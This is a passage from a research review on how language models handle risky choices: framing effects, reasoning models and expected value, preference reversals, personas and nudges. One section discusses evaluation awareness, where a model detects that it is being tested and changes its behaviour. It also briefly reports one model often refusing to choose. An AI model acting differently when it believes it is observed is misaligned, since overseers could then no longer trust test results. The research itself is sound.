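In at least 92% of the changes, therefore, the advice was less favourable under loss wording. The share of groups that changed ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini, and was 33% for GPT-5.

Random variation explains only a small part of this. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the cases in a more conversational style and ran them three times on three models. Two answers to the same wording differed 7.12% of the time, while answers to different wordings differed 34.32% of the time.

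This is a framing effect on advice, but it differs from the reversal that Tversky and Kahneman found. In their problem, loss wording makes people more willing to give up a certain outcome for a gamble. Here the user asks about one action without stating what will happen if they do nothing. Neither the prompt nor the answer scale offers a choice between a sure option and a gamble, so the answers cannot show a switch from one to the other. If acting counts as the gamble, the effect is the opposite of theirs, because loss wording made the models less willing to recommend acting.

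The result is closer to attribute framing, in which people judge the same thing more favourably when its description is positive. A model could just be giving more weight to whichever outcome the user mentions, so prospect theory's curve for gains and losses isn't needed to explain the result.

Responding to the wording might be partly reasonable. A friend who says "there's a 40% chance this won't work" may be hinting at doubts, and a good adviser would notice. The prompts contain no other sign of what the user wants, so a small shift in the model's tone could be a sensible response to context. A change in the recommendation itself is harder to defend when the stated probability of success is the same.

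Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies on the conversational cases. Telling the model to work out both probabilities and ignore the phrasing lowered the rate of changed recommendations from 34.20% to 22.83%. Rewriting the prompt to state both probabilities lowered it to 6.68%. This rewriting made the gain and loss versions identical, so any remaining differences were random variation, and the rate was close to the 7.12% for repeated runs. The method is useful for software that can rewrite its users' questions, but the result does not show that the models became less sensitive to wording.

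### Jev's choices and Jev's probabilities

The size of the effect in this study depends on which changes one counts. In the same set of answers, yes–no reversals occurred in 0.63% of groups and changes of any kind in 32.41%. This problem is more pronounced in the tests that Imperatrice and colleagues ran on the decision model Jev.

In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Jev's founder, Almeida (2026), claims that Jev gives similar answers to similar inputs. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of research on such models, reports that the company describes Jev as "neither small nor an LLM" and has not published its architecture. Jev's results may therefore not carry over to language models, but they are useful here because they include probabilities as well as choices.

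Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev the classic framing problem and an edited version, each under both wordings, and collected 500 responses for each wording of each problem. Jev took the certain option in all but 15 of the 2,000 responses, so its choices showed almost no framing effect. All 15 exceptions came from the original problem under loss wording, with the gamble listed first.

The probabilities look very different. For two options, Jev's reported confidence is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of its preferred option, so the approximate levels in the table follow from the average confidence. The changes are those Imperatrice and colleagues report, averaged over both orders of the options.

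| Problem | What is scored | Gain wording | Loss wording | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Share of responses choosing the gamble | 0% | 3% | +3 |
| Original | Probability given to the gamble | about 5% | about 39% | +34.3 |
| Edited | Share of responses choosing the gamble | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Edited | Probability given to the gamble | about 31% | about 21% | −10.7 |

In the original problem, loss wording greatly raised the probability Jev gave to choosing the gamble, as it does for people, but rarely above that of the certain option. Jev always returns its most probable option, so a rise from 5% to 39% does not change its choice. If it sampled its answers from its probabilities, as a language model does at temperature 1, its framing gap in this problem would be about 34 points, within the range that Chandramouli and Gernand found without cards. Whether a model appears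 "biased" or "robust" can therefore depend partly on how the software turns probabilities into an answer.

In the edited problem, loss wording had the opposite effect on the probabilities, making Jev favour the certain option more strongly. Scoring only the choices would suggest that wording has almost no effect in either problem. The probabilities show a human-like effect in one problem and the opposite effect in the other, so averaging them across the two problems would hide much of both effects.

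The reversal could matter to software that acts only above a set probability. With these averages and a 75% threshold for the certain option, the software would act on the original problem under gain wording (95%) but not loss wording (61%). On the edited problem, it would act under loss wording (79%) but not gain wording (69%).

It is unclear why the direction changed. The original problem is famous, so Jev may have learned the human pattern from descriptions of it, as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o may have done with the deaths in the outbreak scenario. Bose's finding that gpt-oss-120B showed a framing effect when the prompt named the experiment is consistent with this explanation (see "Explanations for human-like and erratic answers"). But Imperatrice and colleagues used only one original and one edited problem, and the two differ in more than familiarity. New problems that vary the topic and the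 sentences separately would show whether the human-like direction is specific to the famous text or the reversal is specific to the edited one.

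## Reasoning training and the way a choice is presented

The six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested all answered without reasoning first, and all showed a large framing effect when given no extra information. Models that work through a problem before answering may behave differently. Ge and colleagues tested both kinds on their three pairs of gambles. The leading models fell into a reasoning group (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and a conversational group (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5).

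Ge and colleagues compared choosers by correlating their choice rates across all versions of the questions. The reasoning models had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with an expected-value maximiser, while the conversational models were all below 0.5. Among the leading models, the highest correlation with the human sample was only 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the reasoning models correlated less with people than the conversational models did. People had a correlation of only 0.14 with the maximiser, probably because the gambles resemble classic problems on which people depart from expected value.

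A low correlation with the maximiser does not have to come from an attitude to risk. Suppose a model picks a given gamble at a rate of 0.5 ± a ± b, where the sign of a depends on which gamble has the higher expected value and the sign of b on which one comes first in the prompt. Its correlation with the maximiser is then

a / √(a² + b²).

If the order of the options has no effect (b = 0), the correlation is 1, even for a model that picks the better gamble only 60% of the time. If order matters twice as much as expected value, the correlation falls to 0.45. Order strongly affected the conversational models, so position bias could explain much of the gap between the groups.

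With only three pairs of gambles, one common preference is also enough to move a chooser from one end of the scale to the other. A person could agree with the maximiser on pairs 1 and 3, but in pair 2 take the certain 3,500 over an 80% chance of 5,000, and gamble when the same amounts are losses. That person's correlation with the maximiser would be 0.33 on the six questions with stated odds. Yet taking the certain gain is a reasonable choice, and most of Kahneman and Tversky's participants chose this way on a similar problem in 1979.

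### Is mathematical training the cause?

Comparing GPT-5.1 with GPT-4.1 can't show what separates the groups, because the two models differ in too many ways. Some open models come in both a conversational and a reasoning version, which allows closer comparisons. The table gives the fitted decisiveness (β) of three such pairs on gambles with stated odds. The fitting procedure capped β at 1,000.

| Model | Version | β, gains | β, losses |
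|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Conversational | 57 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematical | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3-30B | Conversational | 56 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-30B | Reasoning | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Conversational | 215 | 121 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Reasoning | 1,000 | 1,000 |

All three reasoning versions chose more reliably and were closer to the maximiser. In the two Qwen pairs, the fitted curvature hardly differed (0.84 and 0.85 in one, 0.94 and 0.87 in the other). The reasoning versions seem to value money much as the other versions do, but to act on small differences in value more consistently. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is the key difference.

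The Olmo models' training history complicates that conclusion. Their developers first trained them on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers (a method called DPO), and finally with rewards for correct answers. When the odds were stated, the reasoning and conversational versions already differed after the first stage, and the later stages changed little. But the conversational version started its first stage from the reasoning version's checkpoint, so it had already learned from the reasoning examples. Further training on conversational examples apparently undid their effect on these choices. The choices may therefore depend on whether a model calculates before it answers, and not only on whether it has had mathematical training.

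Keeping the model fixed and switching its reasoning on or off is a more direct test. *Sparks of Rationality* reports that models with reasoning enabled were more likely to satisfy basic axioms of rational choice. One of these is transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. With reasoning enabled, Qwen3-4B switched sharply from choosing a sure amount to choosing a gamble as soon as the gamble's expected value became higher.

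Not every study finds that reasoning makes choices more orderly. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) asked six small models to choose between random pairs of lotteries. They fitted many utility functions, including prospect theory's, to the choices and measured how often the best one predicted choices it had not been fitted to.

| Model | Training | Choices predicted |
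|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base model | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base model | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematical | 74% |

A base model is trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Here the instruction-tuned versions were the most predictable and the reasoning model was the least. By contrast, a fitted theory predicted almost every choice made by Ge and colleagues' reasoning models.

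Different model versions may explain part of the conflict. Ge and colleagues used an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math, while Wang, Li and Chen seem to have used one without that tuning. They also note that reasoning models often got stuck in their reasoning and gave no final answer, or gave separate recommendations for different scenarios, so a low score could reflect trouble with the answer format. Some of their lotteries also had equal expected values, so a model that maximised expected value would have had no reason to prefer either option.

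### Stated odds and lists of past payoffs

People often choose differently when they learn the odds from experience instead of reading them. To test something similar in models, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble. For example, a 70% chance of $100 might appear as a list with fifteen payoffs of $100 and five of $0. Ge and colleagues call the resulting change in choices the description–history gap. The models read the lists but did not play the gambles.

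When given histories, every leading model chose less like the maximiser and more like the human sample. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and largest for the conversational models. For gains, β fell from 181 to 11 for DeepSeek-Chat, from 221 to 4.8 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 1,000 to 460 for GPT-5.1. A model that weighed money and probabilities without distortion would pick the better gamble in pair 2 nearly every time with a β of 181, and about 75% of the time with a β of 11.

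Surprisingly, people moved the other way and chose more like the maximiser when they read histories. The models therefore became more similar to people partly because people's own choices changed.

Reasoning training gave less protection in the open models, nearly all of which changed a lot. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's β for gains fell from 1,000 to 7. Later training stages also seem to have mattered for Olmo-3-7B's reasoning version, whose β for gains on histories was 22 after the first stage and 1,000 after DPO. But Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of DPO across their models, and the larger Olmo model already had a β of 418 before DPO.

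It is not clear why histories are harder. The length of the calculation is probably not the main reason, since many models came closer to the maximiser with 100 payoffs than with 20. Histories do require more work, though, because a model has to estimate two averages from a list before it can compare them, rather than multiply two stated numbers.

Of the 54 basic questions, 48 used histories, so the overall correlations for both groups mostly measure how models handle lists of payoffs. When the prompt stated the odds, the conversational models differed more from one another, and some were much closer to the maximiser. A conversational model's low overall score is therefore a poor predictor of its choices when the odds are stated.

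### Asking for an explanation

Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most conversational models' choices closer to maximising expected value, but asking for a brief mathematical explanation often moved them part of the way back. Both kinds of explanation moved Claude Haiku 4.5's choices further from maximising expected value. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the smaller Olmo reasoning model hardly changed.

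Ge and colleagues suggest that models without mathematical training respond to the request for mathematics with more words but no better reasoning. The wording of the instruction may also matter, because models had to give "A" or "B" plus an explanation, which could lead them to give the letter first. A model that does so cannot use the arithmetic it writes afterwards, so any effect on its choice must come from the instruction itself. Asking for the calculation before the letter would test whether the mathematics helps.

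### Newer models that answered more like people

An earlier generation of models seems to show the opposite trend. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families 16 questions from psychology, 100 times each. Ten questions tested beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely. The other six tested preferences: three parts of prospect theory, narrow framing (judging gambles separately instead of together), ambiguity aversion (avoiding unknown odds) and impatience. Bini and colleagues classified each answer as rational, human-like (matching the most common human error) or neither.

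The table shows how the share of answers in each class changed, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Preferences, rational | Preferences, human-like | Beliefs, rational | Beliefs, human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer models minus older ones | −23 | +27 | +41 | −33 |
| Large models minus small ones | −33 | +22 | +24 | −16 |

Newer and larger models were better at questions about beliefs but gave fewer rational answers about preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions and mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes a model's preferences more like people's, while more data and computing power help it answer statistical questions correctly. They did not test either idea.

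The thousands of responses provide less evidence about preferences than they appear to, because a model often gave the same answer to a question in all 100 runs and each question had only one wording. The regressions correctly cluster their standard errors by question, but six questions are too few for those errors to be reliable. Even with these errors, the increase in human-like answers with model size was not significant.

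Bini and colleagues also tested beliefs with a forecasting task. Models saw a graph of past values and predicted later ones. Each value was ρ times the previous one plus random noise, so a forecast five steps ahead should give the current value a weight of ρ⁵. In forecasts one step ahead, the ρ implied by the large models' answers was close to the true value, while the small models overestimated it, as people do. The large models also overestimated ρ in forecasts five steps ahead, but inferring ρ from those forecasts magnifies small errors. If ρ is 0.4, the correct weight is about 0.01, and a weight of 0.05 implies a ρ of 0.55.

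### Why the two trends point in opposite directions

Bini and colleagues tested no reasoning models. The models they used came out between 2022 and 2024, so "more advanced" meant a newer or larger conversational model. They also had each model give its choice first, then a confidence level, then an explanation, so it could not calculate before choosing. Their results therefore do not contradict the finding that reasoning models follow expected value.

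Model generation probably matters as well. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 OpenAI models on a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (points in a game) and sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. It estimated each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount the model values the same as the gamble. For the full-size models, this was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. A model that maximises expected value but takes the sure amount when the two are equal would switch between 9 and 10 tokens, so GPT-5.6's result is almost exactly what such a model would produce.

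Mikaelson and colleagues turned off these models' built-in extended reasoning, although half of the conditions asked for reasoning within the answer. The trend towards expected value therefore does not depend entirely on long reasoning before each choice. It could still come from reasoning training, because newer models may have learned to calculate briefly or recognise the better option without writing anything down. OpenAI changed many things between generations, so the comparison cannot separate these possibilities. The comparison also begins with GPT-4, which Bini and colleagues class as one of their more advanced models, so successive models may have become more human-like up to that point and less so afterwards.

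The choice of questions also explains part of the conflict. In one of Bini and colleagues' questions, the model first receives $1,000 and chooses between a certain $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. It then receives $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. All four options leave it with $1,500 on average, so an expected-value maximiser is indifferent in both parts. Bini and colleagues used expected utility with risk aversion as their standard, so they counted only choosing the certain option both times as rational. They would classify a maximiser that took both gambles as neither rational nor human-like.

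GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro took the certain gain and gambled on the loss in all 100 runs. Random choices would not produce that pattern, so the wording clearly affected them, but the options had equal expected value, so their average outcome was no worse. Ge and colleagues' gambles differ in expected value, so following the wording there can lead a model to choose the worse option. A model could reproduce the human pattern when the options have equal expected value and still choose the better option when they differ.

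Recent models distinguish gambles that are better than the sure option on average from gambles that are worse. In Marks and Vollberg's experiment, GPT-5.2 took 99% of the better gambles and 3% of the worse ones, while GPT-4o mini took 83% and 54%.

Both the older and newer results show ambiguity aversion. All four of Bini and colleagues' largest models gave the human-like answer in every run. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Qwen3-4B with reasoning enabled also strongly preferred a known 50% chance to an unknown one, although it otherwise followed expected value closely. The two options had equal expected values under a neutral guess about the unknown odds, so calculating expected value gave the model no reason to prefer either.

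### Attempts to correct the answers

Bini and colleagues tried to make 12 models more rational by changing the prompt. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 points for preferences and 3.3 points for beliefs. Telling it to think of itself as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share for preferences by 3.9 points and had no clear effect on beliefs.

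More detailed instructions did not make the models' answers more rational. On the three prospect-theory questions, the researchers added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility to the rational-investor prompt. The share of rational answers fell by about 10 points, which was not significant. They then replaced the procedure with a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper and told the models to avoid the mistakes it described. The share of rational answers fell by 29 points, and the share of human-like answers rose by 20.

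Bini and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. The summary also told the models how people answer such questions, and some models may have imitated those answers despite the instruction not to. Models may instead have overcorrected. The summary describes risk aversion among gains as part of a human bias, but the risk-averse choice counted as rational on the $1,000 question. Testing the models with an equally long summary of an unrelated subject would show how much of the fall comes from the extra text.

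The models also labelled their own reasoning as intuitive or analytical. Answers labelled analytical were about 40 points more likely to be rational. This is weak evidence that analysis helped, because the models wrote the label after choosing and may have fitted it to their answer.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

In the experiments so far, models had to choose. Asking for a price instead can reveal a different ranking of the same gambles. Suppose gamble P offers an 80% chance of $10 and gamble D a 20% chance of $40, so both are worth $8 on average. Someone might choose P because it usually pays, but ask $7 to sell P and $9 to sell D. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic documented this pattern, called preference reversal, in people in the early 1970s.

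A person may reasonably prefer the gamble with the likelier prize, and may also plausibly put a higher price on the one with the larger prize. But together, these answers rank P above D and D above P. If the prices are what the gambles are worth to this person, they would pay $9 for D, swap it for P, and sell P for $7, leaving them with neither gamble and $2 less.

A preregistered experiment, still in draft, looked for this pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of gambles, with separate prompts for the choice and for each price, and compared each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings. Let c be the share of runs in which a model chooses P, and v the probability that it prices P above D, with ties split evenly. The inconsistency rate is

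c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

The first term covers choosing P and pricing D higher, and the second covers the reverse. The results for the main prompt format, averaged over the four models, were:

| Measure | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose P, priced D higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose D, priced P higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Smallest disagreement the rates allow | 34.2% | 27.1% |

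A model that chose and priced at random would have an inconsistency rate of 50%, so the first row alone is weak evidence of a reversal. The last row is more informative because it averages the difference between c and v, which would be zero for a random model with enough runs. With the ten runs per question used here, chance would raise the average to roughly 16%, still well below the observed values.

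More reasoning reduced inconsistency in every model, most in Claude and least in GPT-5.5. Inconsistency above the minimum fell from 14.2 to 3.6 points, but the minimum itself fell only from 34.2 to 27.1. Reasoning seems to have removed most of the random disagreement and left most of the systematic disagreement.

Some of that remainder may come from how the measure treats ties. Suppose a model calculates perfectly, prices P and D at $8 each, and always breaks the tie by choosing P. Then c is 1 and v is 0.5, so the model scores 50% inconsistent, all of it in the first term, although its answers do not conflict. Only some of the pairs had nearly equal expected values, so ties can't explain the whole result at the lowest setting. They could matter more at the highest, where models are more likely to calculate. Counting only runs in which the prices clearly differed would show how much ties contribute.

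The models were almost always consistent when one gamble was better in every respect, so they could compare gambles in general. The choice prompt may have drawn their attention to the probability and the price prompt to the amount of money, which is a common explanation for the same effect in people. The prompts were also separate, so a model never saw its earlier answer. It might have avoided the conflict if it had made the choice and set both prices in one conversation.

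### Stability within a task and across tasks

A model's attitude to risk can be stable within a task or across tasks. Stability within a task means giving similar answers when a question is repeated or an irrelevant detail changes, and it is nearly always desirable. Stability across tasks means that a model that is cautious with money is also cautious with, say, medical decisions. This makes the model easier to predict, but different decisions may call for different amounts of caution.

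Mikaelson and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were almost perfectly stable in their token gamble. No change in order, format or wording moved these models' certainty equivalents by more than 0.2 tokens. Claude Opus 5 was much less stable. Its certainty equivalent moved by 0.95 tokens when the order of the options was reversed, and by 1.46 tokens when all eleven questions were asked in one prompt instead of separately.

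Mikaelson and colleagues argue that most new models are stable because they calculate expected value, which gives the same answer however the choice is worded. This method can also make them too uniform across tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and several other models treated each scenario as a purely numerical problem and were surprisingly insensitive to details such as legal constraints. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and adjusted more to the subject, and Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose at all.

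In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) compared six models and 100 people on three longer tasks: steering a drone through wind and obstacles, deciding how urgently patients need care, and investing a portfolio. In each task, the model rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers scored on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive. They measured risk attitude as the average decision score across all levels of rated danger.

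Most models decided consistently within each task. At similar danger ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its most common decision 99.7% of the time on average. Grok 4 did so 80.3% of the time, and only 66% in the medical task. Qwen3-Max's decisions were consistent, but its danger ratings for the same drone conditions varied widely.

Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to most aggressive in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement (Kendall's W = 1) without Grok 4. With it, W is 0.62, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the five models' agreement, although leaving out a model after seeing the results is usually a reason for suspicion. Five models would fall into the same order in all three tasks by chance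 only once in 14,400 times, and the result is still unlikely after allowing for the choice of which model to drop.

However, a stable order may not mean a stable attitude to risk, because the measure compares each decision with the model's own danger rating. If two models always act identically but one gives higher ratings, that one will seem more aggressive because it takes the same actions at higher stated danger. A tendency to rate high or low could carry over to all three tasks and produce the same order in each. Comparing decisions under identical external conditions would avoid this problem. How strongly the models' decisions responded to the danger ratings varied across tasks.

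Sun and colleagues also found that the models covered a much narrower range of attitudes than people did. The sample sizes explain part of this difference. If attitudes are normally distributed, six people chosen at random would, on average, cover only about half the range of 100 people.

Some evidence suggests that a model's attitude to risk in one area of life does not fully carry over to others. Wang, Li and Chen used financial lotteries to train models to imitate choosers with particular utility functions, then gave the models a questionnaire about five areas of life. The model trained to seek risk became more willing to take financial risks, but its answers about health, ethics, recreation and social life changed much less.

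Different measures of the same model can also disagree. Under a neutral prompt, all six models in that study had average scores on a standard questionnaire about financial risk. Yet their lottery choices fitted different utility functions, and some fitted none well. Prompting for boldness or caution moved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's questionnaire score from 44.6 to 15.9, but the reasoning model's only from 31.4 to 21.5. A questionnaire score may therefore be a poor predictor of how a model will choose between gambles, even when both concern money.

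## Explanations for human-like and erratic answers

The same model can answer a risky choice differently depending on the task, the wording and the character it has been told to play. Researchers have proposed several causes, and some experiments can distinguish between them.

### Recognising the experiment

A model may reproduce the famous result of the Asian disease problem because its training data included people's answers. Bose tested this on gpt-oss-120B with the same twelve cells as the sunk-cost experiment (see "Sunk-cost questions put in a single prompt"). The scores are framing gaps, so 0.5 means a gap of 50 percentage points.

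| Content | Prompt | No persona | High agreeableness | Low agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | Blind | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.037 |
| Textbook | Named | 0.619 | 0.562 | −0.319 |
| Invented | Blind | 0.019 | 0.037 | −0.144 |
| Invented | Named | 0.787 | 0.537 | −0.456 |

Without a persona, the model showed almost no framing effect unless the prompt named the study. When the prompt used the textbook version and named the study, the model chose the sure option 99.4% of the time under gain wording and 37.5% under loss wording.

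The effect rose from 0.619 on the textbook problem to 0.787 on an invented one. If the model were simply recalling the published figures, the effect should have been much smaller on the invented problem, which has no figures to recall. The difference is more than three standard errors, but it rests on one scenario of each kind. With the agreeable persona the two scores were about equal, so the rise is less certain than the absence of a large drop. Llama 3.3 70B did show a large drop in Asch's conformity experiment. When the prompt named the study and gave the model the agreeable persona, it followed the wrong majority 46.2% of the time on the textbook line-judging task, but only 3.8% on a version with strings of symbols.

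The model could still have learned a general pattern from framing studies, in which people avoid risk when outcomes are framed as gains and take risks when they are framed as losses. It could apply that pattern to any story, perhaps more readily when it has not memorised a specific answer. A competing explanation is evaluation awareness, in which the model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. Both explanations predict a large framing effect on invented content when the prompt names the study.

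Bose proposes a wrong-label test to separate the two explanations. Researchers would give the model the framing problem but label it as a study of a different effect, such as anchoring. The framing effect should disappear if the model is reproducing a response it associates with the word "framing", and remain if any sign of a psychology experiment is enough to trigger it. Nobody has yet run this test on the benchmark.

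Alternatively, naming the study may only have exposed a sensitivity to wording that the model already had. In blind prompts without a persona, the model took the sure option nearly every time under both wordings, which could hide a large effect, as in the sunk-cost test. The hidden effect would appear if naming the study made the sure option equally less attractive under both wordings. The low-agreeableness persona tests this explanation because it brought both rates down to around 50% in blind prompts, where a strong sensitivity to wording would have been obvious. The score on the textbook problem was only 0.037, so the model had no such sensitivity unless the persona itself removed it.

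Recognition can't explain every framing effect. All six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested showed large framing gaps, though no experiment was named and most of the scenarios were not about disease. Familiarity with a study doesn't guarantee a human-like result either. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 12 classic, well-replicated studies and ran 10 models through them as participants. The models had presumably read about many of these studies, but they matched the human conclusions inconsistently.

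A model can also give a human-like answer after working out the right one. In some of the conformity runs, gpt-oss-120B wrote down the correct line and then gave the group's wrong answer.

### Instructions hidden in a persona

When the prompt named the study, a one-sentence description of a sceptical character (the low-agreeableness persona) reversed the framing effect, so the model gambled more often when the options were framed as gains than when they were framed as losses.

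If the sentence had only made the model's choices more random, the score would have moved towards zero. A clear reversal suggests that the model identified the expected result and produced its opposite, perhaps because its character likes to disagree. The −0.144 in the blind invented scenario doesn't fit this explanation well, since that prompt contains nothing to indicate what to disagree with. Bose warns that the wording of the personas overlaps with the behaviour being measured, so the model may be following an instruction rather than simulating a personality. The planned follow-up uses different words to describe the character's behaviour.

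In an experiment on returning favours, the persona sentence almost entirely determined the answer. A scripted peer asked the model for help that required a sacrifice, sometimes after doing it a favour. With or without the favour, the agreeable persona always helped and the disagreeable one almost never did. Yet neither persona produced a sunk-cost effect, so these sentences don't simply raise or lower the model's general suggestibility.

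*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) used longer lists of adjectives to prompt GPT-4o with different levels of the "Big Five" personality traits. It asked the model what certain payment it would accept instead of each gamble, and fitted prospect theory to the answers. Without a persona, GPT-4o's answers were close to expected value. The level of openness to experience correlated at 0.63 with σ, the exponent for gains, and at 0.44 with the exponent for losses. The paper describes this as human-like, because people who are more open tend to take more risks with gains and fewer with losses.

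No personality prompt made GPT-4o risk-seeking for gains or risk-averse for losses in absolute terms, so higher openness may instead have just brought its answers closer to expected value, and lower openness may have moved them further away. The adjective pairs used to describe the Big Five include unintelligent–intelligent, which psychologists usually class under openness. A model told to respond like an unintelligent person might calculate less carefully, whatever its attitude to risk.

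GPT-4-Turbo's results also suggest that the particular adjectives matter. Its σ for gains fell by 0.096 with each added level of openness, while GPT-4o's rose by 0.039. GPT-4-Turbo mostly followed the human pattern within the low levels and within the high levels, but contradicted it between the two groups, where the prompt switched from words such as "socially conservative" to their opposites.

Demographic descriptions had a strong influence on some tasks and almost none on others. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave two small models 400 personas, half of them men and half women. Llama 3 8B's results were:

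| Task | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "risk-loving" | 44% | 4% |
| Average amount put into shares, out of $10 | $6.33 | $5.11 |
| σ for gains, fitted to gambles | 1.218 | 1.219 |
| λ, fitted to gambles | 0.52 | 0.49 |

The researchers suggest that the models could not carry the personas over into a more complex task. But their prompt also stated each gamble's expected value, which the model could compare with the sure amounts regardless of persona. OLMo 2 7B's fitted σ and λ were all close to 1, as they would be if it relied on that number. Removing the expected values from the prompt would show whether the personas then affected the answers. Whether a model should price a gamble differently for a man and a woman is also debatable, so the personas' lack of influence here is not clearly a failure.

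### Pictures that have nothing to do with the investment

In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) tested whether irrelevant material can change a choice by calling up associations. Eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, chose repeatedly between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. A good stock had a 75% chance of paying $10, and a bad one had a 25% chance. The models had to work out from the stock's payoffs over six rounds whether it was good or bad.

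If p is the probability that the stock is good, its expected payoff is 10p − 5 dollars, so it beats the bond only when p is above 0.8. After k gains in n rounds,

p = 1 / (1 + 3^(n − 2k)).

After one gain in one round, p = 0.75, so the stock is worth $2.50 and the bond is the better choice. After two gains in two rounds, p = 0.9 and the stock is worth $4.

Before each choice, the model saw a picture of, for example, a marriage proposal or a defeated sports team, and described the memories it brought to mind. The model was told that the picture was unrelated to the investment. Zheng sorted the pictures into ten groups, from most negative to most positive. Each step up raised the rate of choosing the stock by 1.68 percentage points, or about 15 points over the nine steps from the lowest group to the highest. Zheng reports an effect of 16.8 points because the paper multiplies by ten instead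 of nine. In the raw data, the rate rose from just under 40% to about 52%.

The same calculation gives an effect of only about 0.3 points on the stated probability that the stock was good, and the estimates stayed close to the correct values.

Zheng attributes the pictures' effect to the memories they call up. When models described the same picture differently, more positive descriptions were associated with more stock purchases. Separate analyses found this association only for positive pictures. The analysis adjusted for previous payoffs, beliefs and choices, but Zheng did not assign the descriptions at random, so something else earlier in the conversation could have influenced both the description and the choice. Inserting randomly chosen descriptions into the conversation would be a stronger test.

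Beliefs and choices are also less separate than the main result suggests. The models normally gave their probability estimates after choosing and seeing the payoff. When Zheng asked for the estimates right after showing the picture, the picture had a small but significant effect on them too.

The models bought the stock far more often than their own stated probabilities justified, even without pictures, so pictures aren't the main reason that choices and beliefs disagree. The models had to answer with a single word, so they could not write out the calculation that gives the 0.8 threshold. A model might instead buy the stock whenever it seems fairly likely to be good, which leaves many close decisions that a cheerful memory could change. The pictures had more influence when a model reported low confidence, and less in the GPT-5 models.

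Zheng also trained two copies of GPT-4o-mini further on invented financial news, one on good news and the other on bad. The copy trained on good news then chose the stock 59% of the time, and the copy trained on bad news chose it 34% of the time. Two more copies, trained on positive and negative restaurant reviews, chose it 51% and 42% of the time, respectively. Because the training text changed while the decision problem stayed the same, this supports part of Payne's hypothesis that models absorb attitudes to risk from language (see "Gain and loss wording in stated problems"). It shows that the mood of the text matters, but not that models learn separate attitudes for sport, business and war.

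### Defaults, suggestions and highlights

Other cues are part of the choice itself, such as a default option, which the chooser gets unless they select another. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, compared 14 models with people in a game where players chose between baskets of hidden prizes. Players could spend points to reveal the contents before choosing.

When the game offered a basket as the default, people took it 88% of the time, compared with 51% when the same basket had no label. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini took the offered default every time. The default was the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their value, and was usually a good choice, so always taking it was less of a mistake than it may seem. Nearly all the models earned 175 to 179 points with it, compared with 175 for people.

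Suggestions are a better test of judgement because the game picked the suggested basket at random. People accepted an early suggestion 35% of the time, and eight of the models did so significantly more often. With suggestions, people earned 171 to 174 points, while most models earned 137 to 166. When the suggestion came after a first choice, some models accepted it less often than people did. People accepted these late suggestions 25% of the time and o3 Mini only 7%, although they were no worse than early ones.

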